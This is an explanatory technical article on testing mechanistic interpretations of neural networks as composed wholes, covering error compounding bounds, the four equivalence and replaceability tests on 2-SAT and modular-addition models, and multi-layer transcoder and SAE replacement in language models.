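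$$d(g_{i+1}(u),\, g_{i+1}(v)) \le L\, d(u, v).$$

To get from the running state $r_{i+1}$ to the model's state $s_{i+1}$, go by way of $g_{i+1}(s_i)$, the result of giving the interpretation's step the correct state. A detour can't be shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so

$$e_{i+1} \le d(g_{i+1}(r_i),\, g_{i+1}(s_i)) + d(g_{i+1}(s_i),\, s_{i+1}) \le L\,e_i + \delta.$$

The old error grows by a factor of at most $L$, and the new step adds at most δ. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives

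$$e_n \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

The next table shows the limit for δ = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 10.23 |

With $L$ = 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.02, however many steps follow. With $L$ = 1, the limit on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in the exact case. With $L$ = 2, the limit roughly doubles with each step. Even a slight stretch matters in a long chain, since with $L$ = 1.1 the limit is 0.16 after ten steps but about 1,400 after a hundred.

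$L$ also determines which steps are most worth improving. With $L$ = 2, the first of ten steps accounts for 5.12 of the 10.23 total, because nine later steps each double its error. With $L$ = 0.5, the last step accounts for half the total.

The recursion also works when δ and $e_i$ are averaged over inputs, but it needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, does not obey it. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) gives an example in which two successive simplifications of a model each have a small divergence, while the divergence of the two together can be arbitrarily large.

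### Why the model's own stretching factor won't do

The detour could instead go through the state that the model's own step would produce from $r_i$. Write $h_{i+1}$ for the model's step, acting on the same kind of state as $g_{i+1}$. Then

$$e_{i+1} \le d(g_{i+1}(r_i),\, h_{i+1}(r_i)) + d(h_{i+1}(r_i),\, h_{i+1}(s_i)).$$

The last term is at most $e_i$ times the model's own stretching factor, so if the model shrinks differences, errors should shrink toward zero under this term alone. The other term is the interpretation's error at $r_i$, a state the running interpretation has drifted to and the model may never produce. The δ from a single-part test bounds the error only at states the model produces, so it doesn't bound this term.

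Suppose, for example, that the model's state is always 0 and each of its steps halves its input, while each step of the interpretation doubles its input and adds 0.01. On the model's own state, every step of the interpretation is off by exactly 0.01. When the interpretation is run on its own outputs, however, its state goes to 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and so on, and reaches 10.23 after ten steps, exactly the limit for $L$ = 2. An analyst who combined the δ of 0.01 with the model's factor of 0.5 would have expected an error of at most 0.02.

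The smaller of the two factors is safe to use if δ holds everywhere. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for learned models of an environment that predict many steps ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Their definition of one-step accuracy covers every possible state, so they can use either the environment's factor or the learned model's. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) extends this kind of analysis from chains to branching networks of functions, again with error limits that hold for every state, not only those that occur.

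Gauderis and colleagues let the analyst measure the tolerance allowed for each component on either naturally occurring data or data from interventions. A tolerance measured only on natural data can be combined with the interpretation's stretching factor, but not with the model's.

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, has found a similar problem. The program's error on states the expert visits corresponds to a single-part test, and its error when it acts by itself corresponds to a run from the input. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that for discrete actions the second error exceeds the first by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. For continuous actions, they prove that the gap can be exponential for any smooth, deterministic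 imitator, even if the system being controlled damps out disturbances. In one of their simulations, sending such a system no control signal eventually worked better than any policy learned from demonstrations.

The proof relies on the learner not knowing how the system responds. An analyst with access to a network can test this by running it from any state, including states that the interpretation has drifted to. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretations of continuous networks must fail, but it is a good reason not to assume that a stable model will correct an interpretation's errors.

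### Worst cases and actual errors

For real networks, the guaranteed limits on error are often too high to be useful. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if the layer's own computation stretches differences by a factor of at most $K$, the simplest bound for the whole step is $1 + K$, which is above 1. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020) calculates how closely one network's weights must match another's to guarantee that the output error stays within a given limit. In its worst-case example, the permitted error per weight shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. For ten layers of 100 neurons, its formula permits an error of only about $4 \times 10^{-25}$ in each weight to guarantee an output error of at most 1. That is far finer than the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, yet networks routinely work well with weights rounded to 16 bits.

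An analyst can tighten the limits somewhat, because $L$ has to hold only between the model's state and the states the running interpretation could have reached, which lie within $e_i$ of it. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) describes a calculation of this kind for disturbances to a network's input. The calculation finds a constant that holds within a given distance of one input, uses it to compute a limit on the disturbance at the next layer, and repeats from there. The result is still a worst case for each layer, and much tighter limits generally require a proof about the particular trained model.

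Actual errors also have directions, which the recursion doesn't account for. With $L$ = 1, ten errors of 0.01 add up to 0.10 only if they all point the same way. If they alternate between two opposite directions, they cancel out, and if their directions are random, the total is typically about 0.03. Later steps can also discard an error, as the final OR often does in the 2-SAT interpretation, where measured error decreases towards the output.

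*DifFRACT* (2026) studies 32 MLPs across 16 layers of a much larger model, the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], and replaces them all with transcoders. The modified model generates each image in four rounds of refinement, so errors can build up over 64 layer passes. According to the paper, a small error per block could compound into a substantial drift, so scores for single blocks don't establish that the replacement works. The sample images kept their composition, object placement and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges, but the block scores alone could not have ruled out an unrecognisable picture.

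## Testing the interpretation as a composed whole

Testing each part separately gives only a loose bound on the error of the whole interpretation, and sometimes no bound. The analyst can instead run the whole interpretation from the input and count how often it disagrees with the model.

### The two composed requirements

Palumbo and colleagues require two things of such a run. The first, prefix equivalence, concerns the states. For every step $i$,

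$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,r_i = s_i\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

After every step of the run, the interpretation's symbol must match the model's on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

Prefix replaceability concerns the answer. For every step $i$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,F_i(\gamma_i(r_i)) = a_n\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Here the interpretation computes the first $i$ steps, the concretization map converts the result into activations, and the model computes the remaining steps from those activations. The final answer must match the one the model gives on its own.

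One procedure covers both requirements. For each test input, the analyst does the following:

1. Run the model, record its activations at every cut and translate them into $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$.
2. Run the interpretation from $s_0$ and record its states $r_1, \dots, r_n$.
3. At each cut, compare $r_i$ with $s_i$. A mismatch is a failure of prefix equivalence at step $i$.
4. At each cut, write $\gamma_i(r_i)$ into the network, let the model finish and compare its answer with the original one. A different answer is a failure of prefix replaceability at step $i$.

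The test inputs don't need labels, because the comparison is with the model's answer, not the correct one. The extra computation is modest. If the network has $n$ parts of equal size, finishing the model's run from every cut takes about $(n-1)/2$ extra full runs per input, or one for a network with three parts.

Component and prefix tests are the same at the first step, and equivalence and replaceability tests are the same after the last step, where the state is the answer. So with three steps, the four tests produce twelve figures, but only eight are distinct.

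### From a count of failures to an error rate

Palumbo and colleagues turn each count into an ε with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ test inputs fail. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a test would produce $k$ or fewer failures with a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j} = 0.05.$$

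With no failures, only the first term remains:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3.0}{N}.$$

For the 2-SAT model, Palumbo and colleagues generated 200,000 formulas for the analysis. They used 120,000 to build the interpretation and its maps and the other 80,000 to test it. The lowest ε that this test set can yield is 2.996/80,000, or 0.0000374. When failures are common, the upper limit is close to the observed failure rate. An ε of 0.182 corresponds to failures on about 18.0% of the test formulas.

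The method assumes that the analyst draws inputs independently from the distribution the claim is about and fixes the number of inputs in advance. Analysts often break the second condition by monitoring the results and stopping once the results look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences for this situation, which remain valid however often the analyst checks the results and whenever the test stops.

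That protection makes the upper limit looser. With no failures in 80,000 inputs, the simplest of Asiaee's formulas gives a limit of about 0.013, hundreds of times the Clopper–Pearson figure. A more elaborate method, which adapts to how little the scores vary, lowers it to about 0.00008. An analyst who can choose the sample size beforehand, as is usually possible with a small model, may as well do so and use Clopper–Pearson.

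### The 2-SAT interpretation under all four tests

The 2-SAT interpretation parses the formula, evaluates it under different truth assignments and takes the OR of the results. Its parser matched the model on every test formula, so the evaluation step receives the same clauses whether they come from the model or from the interpretation. A composed test can therefore reveal little at that step. To see how an early error would spread, Palumbo and colleagues repeated all the tests with a worse version of the interpretation, in which each parsed clause had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one.

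The table shows the results for the decision-tree reading of the neurons. In each cell, the first figure is for the original interpretation and the second is for the version with added errors.

| Test | Step 1 (parse) | Step 2 (evaluate) | Step 3 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 → 0.0942 | 0.182 → 0.182 | 0.00433 → 0.00433 |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 → 0.0955 | 0.182 → **0.212** | 0.0128 → **0.0315** |
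| Component replaceability | 0.0418 → 0.0581 | 0.0128 → 0.0128 | 0.00433 → 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 → 0.0583 | 0.0128 → **0.0312** | 0.0128 → **0.0318** |

At step 1, an error rate of 1% per clause becomes about 9.5% per formula, because a parsed formula counts as correct only if all ten of its clauses are. The chance that all ten survive is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904, which leaves 9.6% of formulas with at least one swapped clause. The true error rate should be slightly lower, since a random clause is occasionally the same as the one it replaces. (The two figures for step 1 differ because Palumbo and colleagues drew the random clauses separately for each test.)

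The component test results at steps 2 and 3 don't change. Both steps still start from states translated from the model's own activations, so the corrupted clauses don't affect them. The prefix test results at the same steps all get worse, and the error rate at the output more than doubles.

Component tests would have exposed the fault, because component equivalence at step 1 rises from almost zero to 0.0942, and any analyst would have noticed that. But these tests can't show how much damage the fault does in later steps.

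Palumbo and colleagues define an interpretation as ε-accurate if all four requirements hold with the same ε at every step. By that definition, the original interpretation is only 0.182-accurate, because it gets the state after step 2 wrong on almost one formula in five. This figure makes the errors look worse than they are, since a single wrong value among the 34 counts as a failure. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce it.

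The simpler reading of the neurons, which uses only disjunctions, shows why a good score at the output can mislead. It is further from the model than the trees are after step 2 (0.309 against 0.182) but closer at the output (0.0029 against 0.0128). This is because the published lists of assignments together contain all 32, so the OR of the 34 values is "yes" exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The composed program is therefore a perfect 2-SAT solver and disagrees with the model only when the model is wrong.

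Despite its excellent score, this interpretation does not help predict the model's mistakes. Two of the 32 assignments never count towards a "yes" in any of the trees, so the program calls a formula unsatisfiable if only those assignments satisfy it. This accounts for at least some of the trees' higher error at the output.

### How the last step absorbs errors

For the version with added errors, the component error rates add up to 0.0942 + 0.182 + 0.00433, or about 0.28, so the component tests guarantee only that the final answer's error rate is at most about 0.28. The measured error rate is 0.0315, about a ninth of that. An analyst willing to accept an error rate of 5% would have rejected this interpretation based on the component tests, but accepted its final answers after running it.

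So composed tests can support an interpretation as well as refute it. The gap between the guarantee and the measured error is even wider for the original interpretation, at 0.186 versus 0.0128.

The OR causes most of the difference. Suppose a satisfiable formula activates five of the model's neurons and the trees predict only four of them. The two lists of 34 values differ, which is a failure at step 2, but each list contains a "yes", so both programs answer "satisfiable". The answer changes only if the interpretation misses every active neuron or predicts one when none are active. With a correct parser, the trees rarely cause the second kind of error, because each tree outputs "yes" only if the formula is true under at least one assignment, so all 34 values are "no" for an unsatisfiable formula.

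The corrupted clauses can cause errors of both kinds, since swapping a clause may make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable or the reverse. If the trees' own errors are as common on corrupted formulas as on the rest, the figures in the table imply that about half of the corrupted formulas lead to wrong values after step 2, but only about a fifth lead to a wrong answer. Many unsatisfiable formulas probably stay unsatisfiable when one clause changes, which leaves the final answer unchanged.

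How often an error in one step changes the final answer depends on the later steps. If the last step computed whether the number of "yes" values was odd or even, a single wrong value would always change the answer. The 2-SAT result is therefore no reason to expect later steps to remove the effect of errors in other interpretations.

The table also shows that replacing a longer prefix can change fewer answers than replacing a shorter one. In the original interpretation, replacing only the first step changes 4.2% of answers, while replacing the first two changes 1.3%. When the interpretation also performs step 2, it avoids the loss of information from writing the clauses back as activations.

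### Modular addition

The second test case is a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-block transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network memorised those pairs quickly but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 rounds of training. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and the researchers studied the network to find out what had changed inside it.

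They concluded that the network adds by rotation. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. In the three-step version that Palumbo and colleagues tested, the algorithm is:

1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. This matches the network's embedding, the table that turns each input number into a vector.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, using the school rule $\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$ and its counterpart for the sine. This matches the attention and the first half of the MLP.
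3. For each possible answer $c$, add up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five values of $k$, and return the $c$ with the largest total. This matches the rest of the network.

When $c$ is the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1. One frequency alone would barely separate it from two wrong answers, whose cosines would be 0.998. But that pair is different for each frequency, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total than any other.

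Nanda and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence:

- **Periodic activity.** The embedding has substantial strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. Attention weights and neuron activations also rise and fall periodically as the inputs change.
- **Output weights.** Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, almost fully describe the map from the MLP's neurons to the answer. Along each direction, the neurons' combined activity follows the predicted sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, which explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of its variance.
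- **Single neurons.** Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85% of their variance explained by a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.
- **Replacements.** Substituting those formulas for the 433 neurons' activations raised the loss (the measure of error used in training) by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

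Palumbo and colleagues compare the first three with component equivalence and the fourth with component replaceability. In their view, nothing corresponds to the two prefix requirements.

This is slightly harsh, because one of Nanda and colleagues' checks comes close to a composed test. They fitted the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which depends only on $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computed the loss from the fitted scores. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. But this check compares no intermediate states, and it measures success against the correct sums rather than the network's own behaviour, so the lower loss reflects a departure from the network's scores.

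Palumbo and colleagues then ran the missing tests. They used linear maps, trained on the original training pairs, to translate between activations and the algorithm's sines and cosines. After step 1, they counted two states as equal if they matched when rounded to three decimal places. After step 2, they counted two states as equal if swapping them would not change the result of either the rest of the algorithm or the rest of the network.

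With these rules they found no mismatches and report an ε of 0.000335. This ε is about nine times the best 2-SAT figure only because the test set is smaller. The held-out 70% is about 8,940 pairs, and 2.996 divided by 8,940 is 0.000335. These are all the pairs the network had not seen in training, so the analyst can check every case for this task, and sampling uncertainty hardly matters.

When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared the states after step 2 by rounding to one decimal place, ε was 1, meaning that the same interpretation that had matched perfectly now failed on practically every input.

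Neither figure should be taken at face value, because the rounding test requires ten numbers to agree at once. If the linear maps are about as accurate as the fits that Nanda and colleagues reported, with some 5% of the variance unexplained, the typical error in each number is about 0.16. Two values that far apart round to the same decimal only about a quarter of the time, so all ten would match about once in a million times. We should therefore expect an ε of 1 even from a state that is roughly right. An ε of 1 does rule out the claim that the network holds the exact sines and cosines, as Palumbo and colleagues themselves conclude.

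The perfect match is weak evidence about the state for a different reason. If two states count as equal whenever they have the same effect on later steps, the comparison after step 2 amounts to an output test. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of equality limits what the equivalence tests can establish about a network's internals.

The analyst learns even less from the final answer. The algorithm's steps are exact identities apart from rounding, so the program returns the correct sum, and prefix equivalence at step 3 confirms only that the network also adds correctly.

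The most informative new result is prefix replaceability after steps 1 and 2. The network still gives its usual answers when it continues from sines and cosines that the algorithm computed and a linear map inserted into the network. This supports the claim that those quantities are sufficient for the network's later computation. The evidence that the network itself computes them still comes mostly from Nanda and colleagues' measurements of explained variance.

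The result also covers only one trained network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later studies of the same task, in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. An interpretation that passes a test on one network therefore needs testing again on another, even if both networks add perfectly.

### How far the evidence goes

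Palumbo and colleagues call their requirements "necessary albeit may not be sufficient in all cases". They have applied them to two small models, and each interpretation has three steps, which leaves little room for errors to build up. They demonstrate compounding only with errors they added on purpose. No other group appears to have published a replication, or results from the same four tests on a larger network.

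Their conference slides describe a valid interpretation as one that survives "interleaving", in which the analyst switches between the model and the interpretation partway through a run. The two replaceability tests cover only some of the possible switches. For three steps, there are seven ways to replace one or more, and the tests cover five. They omit replacing only steps 2 and 3, and replacing only steps 1 and 3. For ten steps, they cover 19 of 1,023 combinations.

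An interpretation can also fail because of the parts of the network it ignores. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity on ten simulated systems with known explanations, altering either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when the interventions included the variables that the explanation leaves out.

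Prefix equivalence involves no intervention. Prefix replaceability overwrites the ignored parts, but in the 2-SAT case always with the same values, either zero or an average. This shows that the model can do without the information in those parts, but not what would happen if they took other values.

Composed tests also need an interpretation that covers every step from input to output, and few exist. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes one possible source. RASP is a programming language for describing what transformers compute, and the method rewrites an entire transformer as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a linear operation can replace each of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its activations. A linear map then recovers the activations at each layer from the program's variables, so the program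 comes with a concretization map.

The size of the exact program grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The method therefore simplifies the program, and each simplification may introduce an error. Testing the simplified program as a whole would measure the combined effect of these errors.

### Reading the four results together

The four tests are most useful together, because the pattern of passes and failures often points to a cause. An interpretation passes a test when ε is below the limit the analyst has chosen.

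| Pattern | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component and prefix equivalence both fail at a step, after earlier steps pass | A fault in that step | 2-SAT, step 2 |
| Component equivalence passes at every step, but prefix equivalence gets worse along the chain | Small errors on different inputs add up | The toy chain of digits |
| Prefix equivalence fails in the middle and passes at the end | A later step discards the errors | 2-SAT, steps 2 and 3 |
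| Equivalence passes, but replaceability fails at the same step | The written-back activations lack something the model uses | 2-SAT, step 1 |
| Equivalence fails, but replaceability passes at the same step | The answer doesn't depend on the mismatched detail, or the written-back values compensate for it | 2-SAT, step 2 |
| Component replaceability passes, but prefix replaceability fails | Several wrong steps together use up a margin that each alone leaves intact | The chain that adds 0.6 twice |

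If the prefix equivalence error at a step exceeds the sum of the component errors up to that step by more than sampling error could explain, the test itself is suspect. Either the code has a bug or the chosen equality is too loose for the proven bound to apply.

If the prefix error is lower than the component error at the same step, mistakes are cancelling out. This happens in the disjunction-only reading of the 2-SAT neurons, where the final OR agrees with the model's answer more often when it is given the interpretation's own values (ε = 0.0029) than when it is given the values of the model's neurons (ε = 0.00433). The model's neurons can all stay below the threshold of 0.5 on a formula that the model still classifies as satisfiable. If the interpretation incorrectly puts a neuron above the threshold, its final answer then matches the model's. Improving step 2 until it matched the neurons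 perfectly would therefore make the final score slightly worse.

Before calling any output ε low, the analyst should also work out what a trivial program would score. Half of the 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable, so a program that always answers "satisfiable" would have an output ε of about 0.5, while one that always gives the same number for modular addition would have an ε of about 0.99. A 5% error rate is therefore harder to reach by luck with 113 possible answers than with two. Baselines for intermediate states can vary just as much. In the 2-SAT interpretation, every unsatisfiable formula produces the same list of 34 "no" values, so a step 2 that always returned that list would match the model on many of these formulas without evaluating anything.

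## Replacing many layers of a large model at once

Nobody has written a complete symbolic program for a large language model, so an analyst can't run one from the input and compare its states with the model's. Researchers instead replace some of the model's layers with more readable substitutes, such as transcoders, and measure how much worse the predictions get. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. A rise of 0.1 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 10%, and a rise of 1 means it falls by about 63%. We call the rise that a replacement causes its damage.

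### Three ways to insert the substitutes

Suppose the model has MLPs $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and $x_i$ is what MLP $i$ reads in an ordinary run. The analyst has trained a substitute $T_i$ for each one. In a run with substitutes, the input that reaches layer $i$ may differ from $x_i$, so we call it $\hat{x}_i$. The three protocols then work as follows:

1. **Single-layer replacement.** Run the model, but at one layer $i$ write $T_i(x_i)$ in place of $m_i(x_i)$. Let the original layers finish and record the damage. Repeat for every other layer.
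2. **Clean-input replacement.** Run the original model and store all the $x_i$. Then run it again and write $T_i(x_i)$ at every layer, using the stored inputs.
3. **Error-propagating replacement.** Run the model once and write $T_i(\hat{x}_i)$ at every layer, so that each substitute works from whatever the earlier ones left behind.

Replacing a single layer tests a form of component replaceability. Replacing the first few layers together, and letting errors carry forward from one substitute to the next, resembles a test of prefix replaceability. However, the model's own attention still runs between the substitutes, so even a perfect score would leave attention unexplained.

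The clean-input and error-propagating runs differ only in the inputs to the substitutes. If the error-propagating run does much more damage, the substitutes have amplified small errors in their inputs. The original MLPs might have amplified the same errors, so this doesn't prove the substitutes wrong. To check, the analyst can insert only the first few substitutes and leave the later layers unchanged. If the damage is small in this run but large when the later substitutes are added, the later substitutes are at fault.

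### Substitutes that work only as trained

How the substitutes are trained matters a great deal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a cross-entropy of 2.71. The researchers trained separate sets of transcoders under each of the three protocols, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, and always minimised the difference between the modified model's predictions and the original's. They then tested each set under all three protocols.

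| Training protocol | Damage under the same protocol | Damage under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four layers at once) |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |

With clean inputs, the best transcoders trained that way lower the typical probability of the right token by about a sixth. When transcoders from the same training take each other's outputs as input, the probability falls to between an eighteenth and a thirty-third of its original value. An analyst who ran only the clean-input test would not have detected this larger drop.

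More surprisingly, transcoders can work fairly well together even when individual ones describe their MLPs poorly. Transcoders trained with propagated errors do much worse when they receive exactly the activations that the original MLPs receive. The paper attributes this to each transcoder having learned a mixture of its MLP's function and a correction for the earlier transcoders' mistakes. Clean inputs contain no such mistakes, so the correction itself introduces error. A damage of 0.32 with all four layers replaced is therefore weak evidence about whether any one transcoder describes its MLP accurately.

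The clean-input transcoders never received inputs containing errors during training, so compensation can't explain their failure. A likely cause is that the training compared only final predictions. Nothing kept the intermediate activations close to the original ones, since no transcoder took them as input. In single-layer training, the model's original later layers have to produce the prediction from the transcoder's output. This probably explains why transcoders trained that way perform best when combined, though together they still do several times as much damage as one alone.

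The paper's own method gives a damage of 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and, on any input, keeps only the pieces that matter. During training, it removes the other pieces in many combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much harm as possible, so the remaining pieces have to work in many mixtures. The pieces also add up to the original weights, so using a subset of them can't introduce a wholly different function.

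The new method is more stable, but it does more damage under clean-input replacement, at 0.42 against about 0.23 for the best transcoders with 16 active features. Its stability under three protocols also doesn't guarantee stability under every combination. When an optimiser searches for the most harmful way to switch supposedly unimportant pieces back on, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. The paper argues that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

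### When a later substitute overwrites earlier errors

An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so any error in a transcoder's approximation of that output stays in the stream until later layers act on it. Many SAEs instead read the whole residual stream at some layer and replace it with a reconstruction.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, studied this second kind of replacement in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Much of what the stream contains at layer 18 was already there at layer 12, and ordinary SAEs have to learn it again at each layer. The researchers therefore fitted a linear prediction of each selected layer from the previous one and trained a second set of SAEs only on what the prediction missed. If $v_{12}$ and $v_{18}$ are the two states of the stream, the new SAE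 at layer 18 learns to reconstruct

$$r_{18} = v_{18} - (A v_{12} + c),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ come from the fit. To return to the original stream, the method adds the prediction back, using its own reconstruction of layer 12:

$$\hat{v}_{18} = A\hat{v}_{12} + c + \hat{r}_{18}.$$

These "residualized" SAEs recover less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary SAEs do: 78.0% to 86.4%, compared with 82.3% to 90.2%, depending on the number of active features. Yet with clean inputs they preserve the model's predictions better at every setting. With 320 active features per layer, cross-entropy rises from 2.260 to 2.398. Part of this advantage may come from using more features, because the formula lets the reconstruction at layer 18 draw on those active at all four layers.

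The ranking is less clear when errors propagate. The ordinary SAEs do better with few active features, but the residualized ones overtake them at 160 and 320.

Poduval and colleagues also introduce a measure of how the layers interact. Let $\Delta_S$ be the damage from replacing a set of layers $S$ together in an error-propagating run, and $\Delta_i$ the damage from replacing layer $i$ alone. The overinteraction is

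$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i.$$

A positive value means that replacing the layers together does more damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs, however, the value for four layers is strongly negative, especially with few active features, which looks like the opposite of compositional error.

At least part of this result probably comes from the overwriting. This is easiest to see in the clean-input version of the test, where the SAE at layer 18 reads the original activation and writes its reconstruction over the whole stream. Later layers receive only this reconstruction, so the SAEs at layers 0, 6 and 12 have no effect on the model's output, and the joint damage equals the damage from replacing layer 18 alone. Overinteraction for this run would therefore be minus the sum of the other three layers' individual damages, and worse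 SAEs at those layers would make it more negative.

In the error-propagating run that Poduval and colleagues used, the last SAE reads a stream that the earlier SAEs have altered. Their errors can pass through the last SAE, but only to the extent that its few active features reproduce them. If all four SAEs drop the same fine detail, the model loses it once, but adding up the damage each SAE does alone counts the loss four times.

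A toy calculation shows how much the measure depends on how errors combine. Suppose each of four replacements alone causes damage of 0.01, so the sum is 0.04. For errors this small, damage grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the damage.

| How the four errors combine | Joint damage | Overinteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Every SAE drops the same detail from the stream | 0.01 | −0.03 |
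| MLP errors add up in unrelated directions | 0.04 | 0 |
| MLP errors add up in the same direction | 0.16 | +0.12 |

The four-layer experiment with transcoders, which replace MLP outputs, fits this picture. Replacing one layer caused average damage of 0.13 to 0.19, so four single replacements add up to between 0.52 and 0.76. Replacing all four together caused damage of 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders, the joint damage exceeds the sum by about 0.04 to 0.23. This comparison is across two very different models, but the excess is positive, as adding errors would lead us to expect.

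Besides overwriting, a practical ceiling on damage could explain the negative values. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, and giving them all equal probability would result in a cross-entropy of about 10.8. If each of the four SAEs alone causes damage of 3, the sum is 12, but the joint damage is unlikely to get that high because the predictions would already be close to useless. SAEs with few active features drop the most detail and do the most damage, so both explanations predict the most negative values for them. Comparing the joint run with a replacement of layer 18 alone would help tell the explanations apart, since the difference is what the three earlier SAEs contribute.

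Poduval and colleagues count values near zero as a success, because the single tests then predict the joint result. The residualized SAEs come much closer to zero when they have at least 80 active features. But the method also carries its reconstruction of layer 12, including the errors, forward to layer 18, whereas an ordinary SAE would encode everything again. Its errors therefore behave more like those of MLP replacements, and the formula itself accounts for part of the shift toward zero. Errors can also accumulate when the value is zero, as in the second row of the toy table, where four replacements do four times the damage of one.

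The gap between clean-input and error-propagating damage is more informative. Poduval and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, replacing four, five or seven layers. The damage from residualized SAEs rose from 0.026 to 0.058 with clean inputs to 0.743 to 1.093 with propagated errors, at least twelve times as much. Ordinary SAEs did roughly twice as much damage as residualized ones when errors propagated, 1.591 to 2.371. Residualized SAEs are an improvement for replacing several layers, but even with them, the typical probability of the right token falls by more than half.

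### Do the errors of transcoder adapters accumulate?

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* comes to a more optimistic conclusion. It compares a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version that had further training to reason at length before answering. In each of the 28 layers, the researchers put the base model's MLP back into the reasoning model and added a small transcoder, called an adapter, which has to supply only the difference:

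$$m_i^{\text{base}}(x) + T_i(x) \approx m_i^{\text{reasoning}}(x).$$

The full replacement passes errors from earlier layers on to later ones, but it still follows the reasoning model closely. On 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's own output, the two models' most likely next tokens differ in 13.6% of cases with an average of 0.1 active features per layer, and in 9.2% with about 10. Without adapters, they differ in 28.5%. Much of this close match comes from the base MLPs, which still do most of the computation, and the adapters don't explain that computation.

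To check the internal states, the researchers replaced only the first $k$ layers, only the last $k$, or only one, and kept the original layers elsewhere. The KL divergence from the original predictions was always lower than with all 28 layers replaced, and it fell steadily as they restored more original layers. They conclude that internal errors "do not accumulate beyond what is reflected in the final output", and that later adapters don't depend on correcting earlier ones.

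The test supports the claim that the later adapters had not learned to repair the errors of the earlier ones. If they had, the first 14 adapters followed by 14 original layers should have done badly, because the original layers were not trained to correct those errors, but this combination did not. The error-propagating transcoders in the four-layer model did fail in a similar way when the researchers changed their inputs.

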